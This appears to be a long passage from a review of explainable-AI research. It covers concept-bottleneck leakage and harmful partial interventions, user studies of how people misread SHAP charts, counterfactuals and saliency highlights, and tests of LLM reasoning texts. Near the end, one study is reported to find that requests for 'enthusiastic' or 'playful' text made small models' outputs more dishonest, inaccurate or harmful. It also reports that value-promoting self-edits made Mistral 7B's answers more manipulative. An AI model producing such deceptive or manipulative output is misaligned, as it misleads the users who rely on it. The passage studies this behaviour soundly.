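A model can lose much of its accuracy when it can use only an incomplete set of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly kept 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups, which left 22 concepts. A model trained to use only those concepts identified the species 47.6% of the time. A second model used the same concepts plus a side channel of 500 unnamed values and reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

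Leakage counts as benign, in Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, if it meets two conditions. Let X be the input, Y the answer, C the true concepts and R the extra information that the model keeps. The condition called sufficiency is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that R holds everything about the answer that the input contains and the concepts miss. Localisation means that whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part of the model that a correction overwrites. If the side channel held its own copy of "black wings: no", a correction would leave that copy in place, and the model could go on using it.

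To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the average error on the answer after the true labels have replaced all the concept values. The link to sufficiency takes one line of algebra. If the second part of the model is flexible enough and corrections leave R alone, the lowest error it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the error only by raising I(Y; R | C). Nothing similar guarantees localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suspects that it emerges because networks favour simple solutions, and using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

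On the 22-concept version of CUB, some leaky models already improved with corrections, but others, including the one with 500 unnamed values, did so only after training with the extra term. Results were similar on four other datasets, except for models that have no separate place for the extra information. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, these models were at first more accurate than the model without leakage, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

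Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The model with the side channel shared an average of 4.31 of these with the model without leakage, compared with only 2.01 without the extra term. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.45. The named concepts therefore seem to play much the same part in both models.

The side channel still matters, since it accounts for a gain of almost 26 percentage points. A person who sees the 22 concepts therefore gets only a partial explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and replies that a model without leakage would explain no more and be wrong more often. This is a strong reply as long as the person knows that the list is partial. If the screen shows 22 concepts and no hint of the other 500 values, the person may come to the out-of-scope reading that the concepts alone produced the answer.

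### Correcting some concepts but not others

In October 2026, five researchers, including Espinosa Zarlenga, published a reply to this argument. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define what they call intervention harm. Let R(S) be the average error on the answer when the concepts in a set S have their true values, the other concepts keep their predicted values and the side channel stays fixed. The harm from correcting S is

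η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where ∅ means that nobody has corrected anything. A positive value means that the true corrections made the model worse on average. The harm is partial if S leaves out some of the named concepts.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harm. For any amount of harm, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding, and correcting a concept does at least that much harm.

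The proof constructs such a case from two fair coins, C, which is a named concept, and U, which is not. The model has to predict Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1, say 10. Its value for C is wrong 1% of the time. Its side channel stores 0 if U equals the model's value for C and 1 if they differ. The second part of the model works out U by comparing the side channel with the concept value. Suppose both coins are 1, so the right answer is 11, but the model's value for C is 0.

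| | Value for C | Side channel | U worked out from these | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Before the correction, the model gets U right even though it gets C wrong, because the side channel records how U relates to the wrong value. The correction changes C but not the side channel, so the model now gets U wrong, and U counts ten times as much as C. The average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, and the harm grows without limit as b increases. Sufficiency nearly holds, because the side channel lacks only 0.08 of the 1 bit it should contain, and this gap shrinks as the model's mistakes about C become rarer.

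The theorem shows a weakness in the two conditions more than in the training method, because a model trained to have little error after full correction would be penalised heavily for storing U this way and would do better to store U itself. It also shows that the harm from corrections has no upper limit. Espinosa Zarlenga's original paper had already conceded the weaker point that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, since their effect depends on how the second part of the model uses its inputs.

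Both papers hold that real concept lists are usually incomplete, that strict models then lose accuracy, that some leakage can be acceptable, and that training on corrected concepts helps. They disagree on whether good results after full correction are enough. Verghese and colleagues argue that they are not, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and a user will check only a few.

Their remedy penalises each correction that increases the model's error. During training, the system picks a random set of concepts to correct, then one more. The penalty is the amount by which the extra correction increases the error on an example, or zero if the error does not increase. The penalty can change the side channel and the second part of the model but not the concept predictions, so training cannot reduce the penalty by distorting the values shown to the user.

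Verghese and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones. They checked all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five named concepts. Without either training term, 84% of the orders led to harm along the way. Training on full correction removed the harm at the end of the sequence but not in the middle. Adding the penalty for harmful steps reduced the greatest partial harm by up to 99.7%.

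A test on photographs used 80 lists of 50 concepts, drawn from CUB's full set of 312, with three models trained on each list. The concepts were then corrected in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the error by 0.0198 on average. With training on full correction, it reduced the error by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful stage. Adding the penalty lowered that share to 51.4% and the greatest harm from partial correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004. More harm occurred with lists that revealed less about the species.

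These percentages make the problem look larger than it was on average, because an order counted as harmful if the average error at any intermediate stage rose more than 0.00000001 above its starting level. An increase of 0.0054 corresponds to lowering the probability of the right species from about 0.700 to 0.696. But averages over 2,374 photographs can hide single cases like the bird with the red wing, where one true correction reverses the answer.

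The models identified about 78% of the species under all three kinds of training. The average squared error of the concept values rose from 0.141 with ordinary training to 0.156 with training on full correction and 0.146 with both terms, so the ordinary model was slightly more accurate for someone who reads the concepts without correcting any.

### Updating the side channel too

In the coin example, the harm occurs because the side channel stays the same when the concept changes. Marcou and colleagues built a model that updates both the concept and the side channel. It learns how the named and unnamed values vary together, and when a person corrects one value, it shifts the related ones to match.

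With 20 unnamed values, this model identified 68.2% of the species on the 22-concept version of CUB, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without them. Correcting all 22 concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. Its training included Espinosa Zarlenga's term for full correction, which made a large difference when there were many unnamed values. With 500 unnamed values and without that term, corrections left the accuracy almost unchanged, although the concept values improved just as much as they did with the term. A user would have seen the explanation become more accurate while the answer hardly changed.

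Automatic updates can also introduce errors. On the animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly reduced the overall accuracy of the concept values, and later ones raised it. A person who corrects "stripes" may not expect this to change "hooves", and may not notice if the new value is wrong.

### Telling a model to stop using a concept

Correcting a concept repairs a single prediction, whereas concept-level debugging changes the model for all future inputs by letting a person reject a concept or prototype as a reason for a prediction. For the husky classifier, the person would say "snow" should never count towards "wolf".

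The overview by Teso and colleagues lists several early methods of this kind, including one by Stammer and co-authors (2021) and ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and co-authors (2022) introduced for part-prototype networks. In these methods, the person adjusts how much a concept or prototype counts, and the system retrains the model with an extra term in its objective. This term might, for example, grow with the importance score of a rejected concept, penalizing the model for continuing to use that concept.

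Later work has tried deleting concepts outright. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose concepts to delete from a model after the data had changed, for example when concepts that used to occur together no longer did. Deleting the concepts they chose worked better than deleting random ones and only slightly worse than further training or an automatic search. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) combine deletion with retraining.

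Leakage limits all these methods. Deleting "snow" removes only the information in the variable with that name. If "thick fur" also varies with the whiteness of the background, the model can still use the snow through that variable. Retraining may even strengthen this dependence, because the snow still helps to predict the label.

### Corrections by real people

Almost all the corrections in these tests are simulated and error-free. They come from the same labels used to train the model, so they cannot show whether a user means something different by a concept's name. Only a few studies have involved real users.

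Furby and colleagues gave 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology a model that described skin photographs by concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to concept values, 14 of which altered the model's answer. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards. Of the 52 who could change concept values, 23 made a total of 243 changes. In both studies, the changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers, except in a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate.

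Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not weigh concepts as people do. Another possible reason is that many of the changes were not meant as corrections. They counted 45 of the 93 changes in the skin study and 160 of the 243 in blackjack as adjustments, such as moving a slider to a middle position or changing the same concept repeatedly. Participants often put the old value back, and seem to have been testing what the model would do. A simulation that copies true labels includes no such tests. The interface may also have contributed, because it offered continuous sliders for yes-or-no concepts.

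Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies with simpler controls. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Its explanations used six concepts, which one group of participants could change. The table shows how often participants were right.

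| Task | No model | Model's answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the email study, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with no model. In the sparrow study, only the two kinds that included concepts were clearly better than no model. Being able to change the concepts made no significant difference overall, and about a third of the people who had this option never used it. In the sparrow study, those who did use it were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the model's answer. This may be because they were more motivated, although leaving out the people who made no changes did not raise accuracy in the email study.

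People overlooked most of the model's mistakes about concepts. They changed 33% of the wrong values for sparrows and 22% for emails. They also changed 5% of the right values for sparrows and 9% for emails. Even these small shares matter, because right values usually outnumber wrong ones. If five of the six values for an email were right, people would make about two harmful changes for every useful one.

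Participants were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The sparrow concepts were visible features such as a striped chest, and the researchers had checked by hand that each photograph showed them. The email concepts included "operational tone" and "problem alert", which careful readers can disagree about. The sparrow task was also less familiar, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clear concepts. But some of the email changes counted as errors may have come from participants who used these terms differently from whoever labelled the data.

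## Experiments with people: what readers take charts and scores to mean

People have to decide what an explanation means before they can correct it. Researchers study this step by showing people a chart or a set of scores and asking what they can conclude about the model from it. The explanation doesn't contain the answers to some of the questions, so anyone who answers them must have added something to it. In the nine interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues also asked people how they reached each answer.

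### One applicant, three explanations

None of the nine participants had formal training in machine learning, but all had applied for a credit card. They considered Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31, and he needed 50. The network used six features, such as the percentage of his available credit he had used and the percentage of payments he had made on time.

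The participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time:

- A bar chart of importance scores, computed with SHAP, showed how far each feature had moved Alex's score up or down compared with an average applicant.
- A counterfactual explanation listed the smallest set of changes to his features that would have produced the score he needed.
- Response curves, known technically as individual conditional expectation or ICE plots, showed how his score would change if one feature took other values while the other five stayed the same.

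Nine people spent two minutes with each explanation, then answered four questions using only what was in front of them. No explanation settles all four. The table marks the questions each explanation settles, and the numbers show how many people drew an unsupported conclusion about the questions it doesn't settle.

| Question | Importance scores | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
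| Which three features affected the score most? | settled | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt? | settled | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing this feature raise the score? | 4 | 1 | settled |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | settled | settled |

Four people took a negative importance score to mean that the feature's value should be increased. One reasoned that three features had counted against Alex, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a feature can also count against someone because its value is too high. Suppose a model uses only the number of past loans, and gives a score of 30 for two loans, 50 for five and 30 for eight. If the three numbers are equally common, the average score is 36.7, so people with two loans and people with eight all get an importance score of −6.7. More loans would help the first group and fewer would help the second,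 but the bar chart looks the same for both.

All nine people judged importance from the response curves. One thought that the on-time payment rate had affected Alex's score most because its curve was the steepest. A steep curve shows that changing the feature would change the score a lot, whereas a SHAP score measures the effect of the feature's current value compared with the average. Suppose each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds 1 point to the score, and each extra percentage point of credit used takes off half a point. An applicant with an average payment record who has used 40 percentage points more credit than average gets SHAP scores of 0 for on-time payments and −20 for credit used, although the curve for on-time payments is steeper.

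This second reading has some basis, since sensitivity to change is one of the competing definitions of importance, but the question was about the score Alex had actually received. Seven people made a similar unsupported inference from the counterfactual, assuming that the features in the smallest change had mattered most. A feature that lowered the score more could be missing from that change because it would have to move much further to make up the difference.

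The problem may be even worse than the table shows. To work out how Alex could reach 50, all nine assumed that they could add up the gains from several response curves. Each curve keeps the other five features fixed, so the gains add up only if the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the values of the others, which isn't guaranteed in a neural network.

### Why more explanations did not help

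Xuan and colleagues then put all three explanations, which together answered all four questions, on one dashboard. People tended to choose the explanation they found clearest and use it for everything. One participant ranked the features by their curves, then took the importance scores as confirmation because they seemed to agree with that ranking. Two charts can agree about one applicant while measuring different things, so the scores made a bad inference seem better supported. Another participant could not understand the importance scores and relied on the curves alone.

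In the last part of the interview, people typed questions to a chatbot, which picked a suitable explanation and showed it to them. This gave them the right information, but they often kept their old reading of the first chart. One person who had studied Alex's importance scores saw a chart of importance across all applicants and found the different ranking "very confusing". Another read the importance scores and still thought that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot did not tell them why the first explanation could not answer their question, so nothing challenged the assumption behind their mistake.

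The interviewers then asked whether the first explanation alone could answer each of the four questions. Someone can learn the right fact about Alex and still misjudge what the explanation can answer. For explanation-based interaction, this misjudgment matters more than getting the fact wrong, because the person will see the same kind of chart with the next prediction. But the participants had just defended their answers aloud, which may have made them unusually reluctant to change them.

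### Telling readers what a chart cannot show

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that addresses how a user reads the current chart before it offers a new explanation. When the user asks a question, a language model compares it with a stored description of the chart, which covers the chart's purpose, how it is computed and what a reader cannot infer from it. If the chart doesn't contain the answer, the chatbot explains why and then shows an explanation that does. For example, if someone looking at a response curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve varies only one feature and so cannot show how features rank, then displays the importance scores.

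The design follows research on teaching, which found that texts that give the correct explanation tend to change beliefs more when they also name the misconception and explain why it is wrong.

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who saw either importance scores or response curves. For each type of explanation, they randomly assigned people to one of three groups of 51 to 54. The first group saw the explanation with a short note about what it shows. The second could also question a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but showed no other explanation. The third used the full Explanation Navigator.

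Everyone studied two sample applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question. The table shows the share of right answers.

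| Group | Importance scores, within scope | Importance scores, out of scope | Response curves, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Told its limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Told its limits and given a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

A general habit of choosing "cannot tell" more often does not seem to explain the results for people using the full version with importance scores, because their accuracy on questions within scope rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. Through such a habit alone, they would have had to switch 52% of their other answers to "cannot tell" to raise its share from 28.7% to 65.7% on questions outside the scope. Switching at the same rate on questions within scope would have cut their accuracy there to about 33%.

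For response curves, accuracy within scope was also 13.4 percentage points higher with the full version than with the explanation alone. Overall accuracy on the curves was 40.1% with the explanation alone, 49.2% for people who heard only about the limits, and 72.0% with the full version. Since four of the ten questions were within scope, these totals imply accuracies of about 76%, 72% and 89% on those questions. The drop from 76% to 72% may be chance, but it would also fit with hearing about the limits making people slightly too cautious.

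Coaching is a more serious concern. The introduction to both chatbots told people to find out what the chart could and could not show, and suggested questions close to those in the test, such as whether improving the on-time payment rate would increase the score. Some people may have learned which types of question call for "cannot tell" without understanding why. Coaching cannot easily explain the full version's advantage over the one that explained only the limits, because both groups read the same introduction. But it may exaggerate the gap between these two groups and the group without a chatbot. The test also came right after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

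The interviews tested a chatbot that supplied a suitable explanation without discussing limits, but the online study did not. The online results therefore show that a second explanation adds something to a statement of limits, but they do not show how much the second explanation would achieve by itself. Even with the full version, people missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions.

People who heard only about the limits of the importance scores rated the chart as less detailed than did people who saw the same kind of chart without a chatbot. They understood the chart better but were less satisfied with it. Ratings rose again among people who received the full version.

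### Confidence is a poor guide

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, the earlier study by Xuan and colleagues, people labelled each statement as true, false or impossible to infer, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Their best result on statements beyond an explanation's scope was 39%, for counterfactuals, which is hardly better than guessing. People who did well on what the explanations conveyed were no better than others at recognising the explanations' limits.

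One of these statements accompanied a chart of feature importance for a model that predicted diabetes risk. It claimed that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars showed how important each feature was, but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. People who called the statement true may have relied on what they knew about diabetes. Even if they were right about the disease, the model could easily behave differently.

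People who wrongly thought the importance chart settled such a statement were more confident than people who saw that it did not. On statements about what the chart did convey, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. A system that asked users how sure they were before accepting a correction would therefore not reliably catch out-of-scope readings, and might favour them.

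People can also be overconfident about what single cases reveal about a whole model. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people a table of 16 loan requests, with cells shaded by SHAP score. Participants could load other requests and try out ones they made up. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, wrote down how they thought it worked, and then answered eight questions that asked them to predict its behaviour.

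The 40 people in supervised sessions got an average of 2.85 predictions right and the 107 people online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups lowered their ratings after seeing their results. The supervised group's average fell from 4.60 just after they explored the table to 3.73, and the online group's fell from 4.75 to 3.64.

Chromik and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something complicated until they have to explain it. The supervised sessions fit this well, because the average rating there dropped to 3.95 as soon as people had written their explanations. The online average barely moved until people saw how many predictions they had got right. Anyone might lower their rating after learning that they got fewer than three out of eight right, so the online drop is weaker evidence for the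 illusion. The low number of correct predictions is the firmer result in both groups.

### Data scientists and other specialists

Training in machine learning does not remove these problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a model that adds up one visible curve per feature, like the pneumonia model described earlier, and five used SHAP charts of a different model. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise, most of them flaws in the data, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem.

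The participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, while rating their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four people noticed the problem. Another participant dismissed the jump with the words "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

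That person read the curve correctly, since the model did treat 38 as a special age, but mistook a fault in the data for a fact about income. A data scientist who makes this mistake has no reason to correct the data. A chart of a model's behaviour can make such a fault visible, but it doesn't show whether the pattern comes from a fault in the data or from something true of the world.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The scrambling lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for use. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tools. Across the survey, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral. Few could accurately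 describe what the charts showed, even though everyone had access to a tutorial.

Results were more encouraging in a smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021). Most of its ten machine-learning practitioners successfully used a new explanation tool to answer questions, although they struggled with background ideas such as how common each class is before the model sees any evidence. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. The people in Kaur's study also had tutorials, so the results may differ because of the quality of the teaching or the difficulty of the task.

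Xuan and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Collaris and co-authors also found that data scientists' expectations of importance scores did not consistently match the methods' assumptions. Chromik and colleagues mention an earlier observation by Collaris and co-authors that users did not question explanations of single predictions, even when the researchers provoked them to.

Specialists outside machine learning disagree about whether such charts are helpful. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussed what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One said that SHAP explanations made the model understandable, while two thought they could mislead. Some wanted more information about the individual features, or examples in words. One comment was that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation".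 That may be true of a complaint, which a person at the bank can interpret, but a correction sent straight to a model depends much more on what the customer took the chart to mean. These opinions do not measure how often people misread the charts.

### Size, colour and the reader's own opinion

Some misreadings come from the way an explanation looks. Several participants in Kaur's study drew wrong conclusions because the charts used different scales, which many of them had not noticed. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports the same problem with SHAP charts. The software draws long bars even when every feature contributes little. Eight people complained that the changing scale had misled them and that they needed extra time to find the real contributions.

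Readers can misread highlighted text in similar ways. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded in red. They told the workers that a darker shade meant more influence on a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so the workers could not infer the right answer from what the words meant.

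The shade had by far the strongest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people broadly read the highlights as intended. But at the same shade, they rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words cover a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ones, which suggests that people also drew on their own view of what should matter.

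One worker who was shown a red full stop said they did not see why punctuation should be important, and chose a 3 despite the colour. This worker understood the signal but doubted it, which is a different failure from being misled by the size of a coloured box. Such doubt may be sensible when an explanation is unfaithful, but it is a problem when the model really does rely on punctuation, which is the kind of flaw a correction should fix.

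Schuff and colleagues again found effects of word length and sentence length with German sentences and a fact-checking task. Word length also had an effect when they replaced the random shades with scores from Integrated Gradients, but not when they showed the scores as bars instead of shading. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of the effects, including the word-length effect, with SHAP scores on passages from Wikipedia. Its main finding is that the words next to a highlighted word also influence how people rate it.

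### Two accounts of why readers fill the gaps

Readers who go beyond an explanation have to get the missing information from somewhere. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people understand the behaviour of a machine much as they understand the behaviour of other people. Psychologists call the everyday ideas involved folk concepts. The argument uses an example in which a self-driving car hits a wall:

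- Dirt on the camera leads the car to misread a sign for 20 km/h. The sign and the dirt are causes of how the car represents its surroundings.
- The car represents the limit as 50 km/h. This is its internal representation.
- A hidden bump then throws the speeding car off the road. The bump is an external cause, because it changed the outcome without changing what the car represented.
- Had the camera been clean, the car would have driven at 20 km/h and the accident would not have happened. This is a contrast case, which shows what difference a cause made.

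Most explanation methods supply only some of these parts. Suppose a model judges the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" to be positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". The highlight identifies a cause but not how the model represents the word. One reader may assume that the model treats the word as a country and would react differently to "Indian", and another that the model treats it as a kind of food and would react differently to "fish". This is the same ambiguity as with the red sports car, and each reader will probably resolve it by considering what they would have meant.

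Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it gives the reader a picture of the model that further observations don't contradict. They recommend explanations that supply all the parts, along with ways for people to test their understanding on new cases. But whether people find a contradiction depends on which cases they check. The interviewee who found the same ranking in the curves and the importance scores had a picture that was consistent but wrong.

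Xuan and colleagues attribute more of the cause to the explanation itself. They call an explanation leaky if a reader needs to know something about how it was made that isn't shown. A response curve works well enough for seeing what happens if one feature changes. It becomes leaky when someone uses it to rank features, because the screen doesn't show that the method varies one feature at a time and holds the others fixed. The reader then invents a rule, such as "steeper means more important".

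The two accounts are compatible, since one is about where people get the information they fill in and the other is about which information is missing. Each fits some of the evidence better. The worker who doubted the red full stop was judging the model by human standards, as the folk-concepts account would predict. The rule about steep curves looks more like a guess about charts than about minds. The large gap between questions within an explanation's scope and those beyond it also fits the idea that readers have trouble when they need something the chart conceals, though it doesn't show where their guesses come from.

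The accounts lead to different designs. Jacovi and colleagues want the explanation to tell a complete causal story, whereas Xuan and colleagues would mention a limit only when it bears on a user's question, because listing every assumption in advance could overwhelm people. Their online study supports telling people about limits but did not compare this with giving a fuller explanation from the start. Neither team has tested the accounts against each other. One possible test would present the same response curves as a description of a simple spreadsheet formula, which few people would think has a mind. If readers still took the steepest curve to be the most important, the mistake would more likely come from what the chart leaves out than from treating the formula as a person.

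## Experiments on written explanations from language models

Language models seem to avoid most of the problems described so far, because they can explain answers and take corrections in the user's own language. When an explanation only highlights a sports car, the user has to guess whether its colour or its shape mattered. A language model can write "because it is red", and the user can reply "ignore the colour" or ask what an unclear explanation means. Nobody has to label concepts in advance, because the model learned its vocabulary from text people wrote for one another.

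Reasoning text, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, seems to show users the model's working more directly than importance scores do. Importance scores describe a computation from outside. A language model produces text a piece at a time, and everything it has written so far is an input to what comes next, so its reasoning text is part of the computation that leads to the answer. Models also answer more accurately when they write such text.

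Written explanations give the user and the model shared semantics only if the user can tell how the model uses its sentences, and if words affect the model as the user expects. Researchers have tested both conditions.

### Which step led to which

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports an experiment on the first condition, in which people had to say which earlier sentence of a reasoning text had influenced a later one. A reader who cannot identify that sentence is guessing when they explain how the model reached its answer.

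The researchers first had to establish the right answers. They took 30 reasoning texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school maths problems, and treated each sentence as a step. To find out whether a target step depended on an earlier step, they deleted the earlier step, kept all the others and had the model write the target step again. In symbols, step t depends on step c if

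M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s_c) differ in meaning,

where q is the maths problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the steps before the target, and M gives the next sentence the model writes. They switched off random sampling, so only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a dependence and ratings of 8 or more as none, and the researchers left out the cases in between. They also checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

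Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a maths problem and the reasoning text up to a target step, with four earlier steps marked. Participants had to find the only one of the four whose deletion would change the target step. As a hint, they saw how the new target step would begin. The best performers earned a bonus.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer among the marked steps is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started planning what to find first instead of stating the length of a sprint. Another marked step is the more natural choice because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

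Participants got an average of 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same step, but the popular choice was right on only 10 of them, or 40% (the abstract gives 42%). Guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

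Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so readers of Qwen-3's texts probably had firm expectations about how the sentences connected, and these led them away from the right step.

### What deleting a sentence can show

Some readers may have answered wrongly because they understood dependence differently from the test. In the sprint question, the model can get the 60-metre figure from the sentence that restates the problem or from the problem itself. If the sentence is deleted, the problem is still there, so the test shows no dependence even if the model normally takes the figure from the sentence. A reader who picks that sentence has a reasonable idea of where the information came from. The instructions explained that the question was about deletion, but a reader has to notice the second source to apply them correctly.

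The test also counts changes that make no difference to the answer. In a question about a dance class, the model worked out 25% of 16 by dividing by 4. When the researchers deleted the step "Let me calculate 25% of 16", the model multiplied by 0.25 instead, which also gives 4. People who want to correct a model usually care more about what its answer depends on than about such changes. The experiment did not ask participants to predict an answer or find an error.

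The study also had no comparison with text written by people. If someone deleted a line from a student's worked solution and asked the student to continue, readers might be just as bad at predicting which deletions would change the next line. The problems were so easy that both models solved all of them, so the models may have needed the text less than they would for harder ones.

Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who corrects a model by editing its reasoning. Rewriting the sentence that seems to contain the mistake may have no effect, while changing a phrase that seems to add nothing may change what the model writes next.

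### Asking for enthusiasm

People also correct language models with single words, by asking for a more "enthusiastic" or less "formal" text. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) compares how such words change a model's output with how people expect them to change it. It tests two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Checking every pair of words by hand would take too long, so they first searched for likely surprises. For each word w, they had the model write texts with w in the request, then computed

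e(w) = gradient of log p(text written for w | the same request without w).

This is the direction, averaged over 100 requests, in which the model's internal representation of the plain request would have to move to make the text more probable. If two words have nearly the same direction, the model treats them as similar instructions. Three crowd workers judged each pair of words, saying whether they would expect one word to bring the other with it, and a judgement counted only if all three agreed.

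For pairs on which the model and the crowd workers disagreed, the model wrote on 100 topics with and without the word. GPT-4 then judged which version showed more of the unexpected quality.

| Model | Word in the request | Unexpected quality | Share of topics on which the word increased it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | enthusiastic | dishonest | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | humorous | inaccurate | 100% |
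| Llama 3 8B | playful | harmful | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | witty | disrespectful | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | quirky | insulting | 97% |

GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic article more dishonest than the plain one in 97% of comparisons, but the difference could be small, so this doesn't mean that nearly all the enthusiastic articles contained lies. Some of the differences were serious. One enthusiastic article said that the James Webb Space Telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, and presented this as a possible sign of life. GPT-4 was a fairly reliable judge. When three people agreed on a comparison, it agreed with them 97% of the time.

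These are also the most striking results of a search for disagreements. In a sample of the pairs that the search found for Llama 3, the word increased the unexpected quality 79.7% of the time. For pairs that crowd workers thought unlikely, chosen without looking at the model, it did so 48.1% of the time. This is about what we would expect if the words had no effect, since GPT-4 would then pick each version about equally often. Most words do not have most side effects, but a user cannot tell which ones do.

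The study compared the models with people's expectations of enthusiastic writing, which may be naive. It did not examine enthusiastic writing by people, who may exaggerate too. Even if they do, someone who asks for a livelier article gets a less accurate one without having asked for it. Jones and colleagues suggest asking for "energetic" text instead.

The side effects matter more when a developer trains a model on its own edits, as in Constitutional AI, where a model revises its answers to fit written principles. When Mistral 7B edited answers to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models, the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time. Training on such edits would make the model itself more manipulative. Both models are small and old, so the same edits may not have the same side effects in current models.

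### How likely is "likely"?

Words for probability are easier to compare because people and models can both express them as numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate 11 of these expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the averages with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Some people place "possible" near 0 and others near 50, so a model that copied the human average would match few readers.

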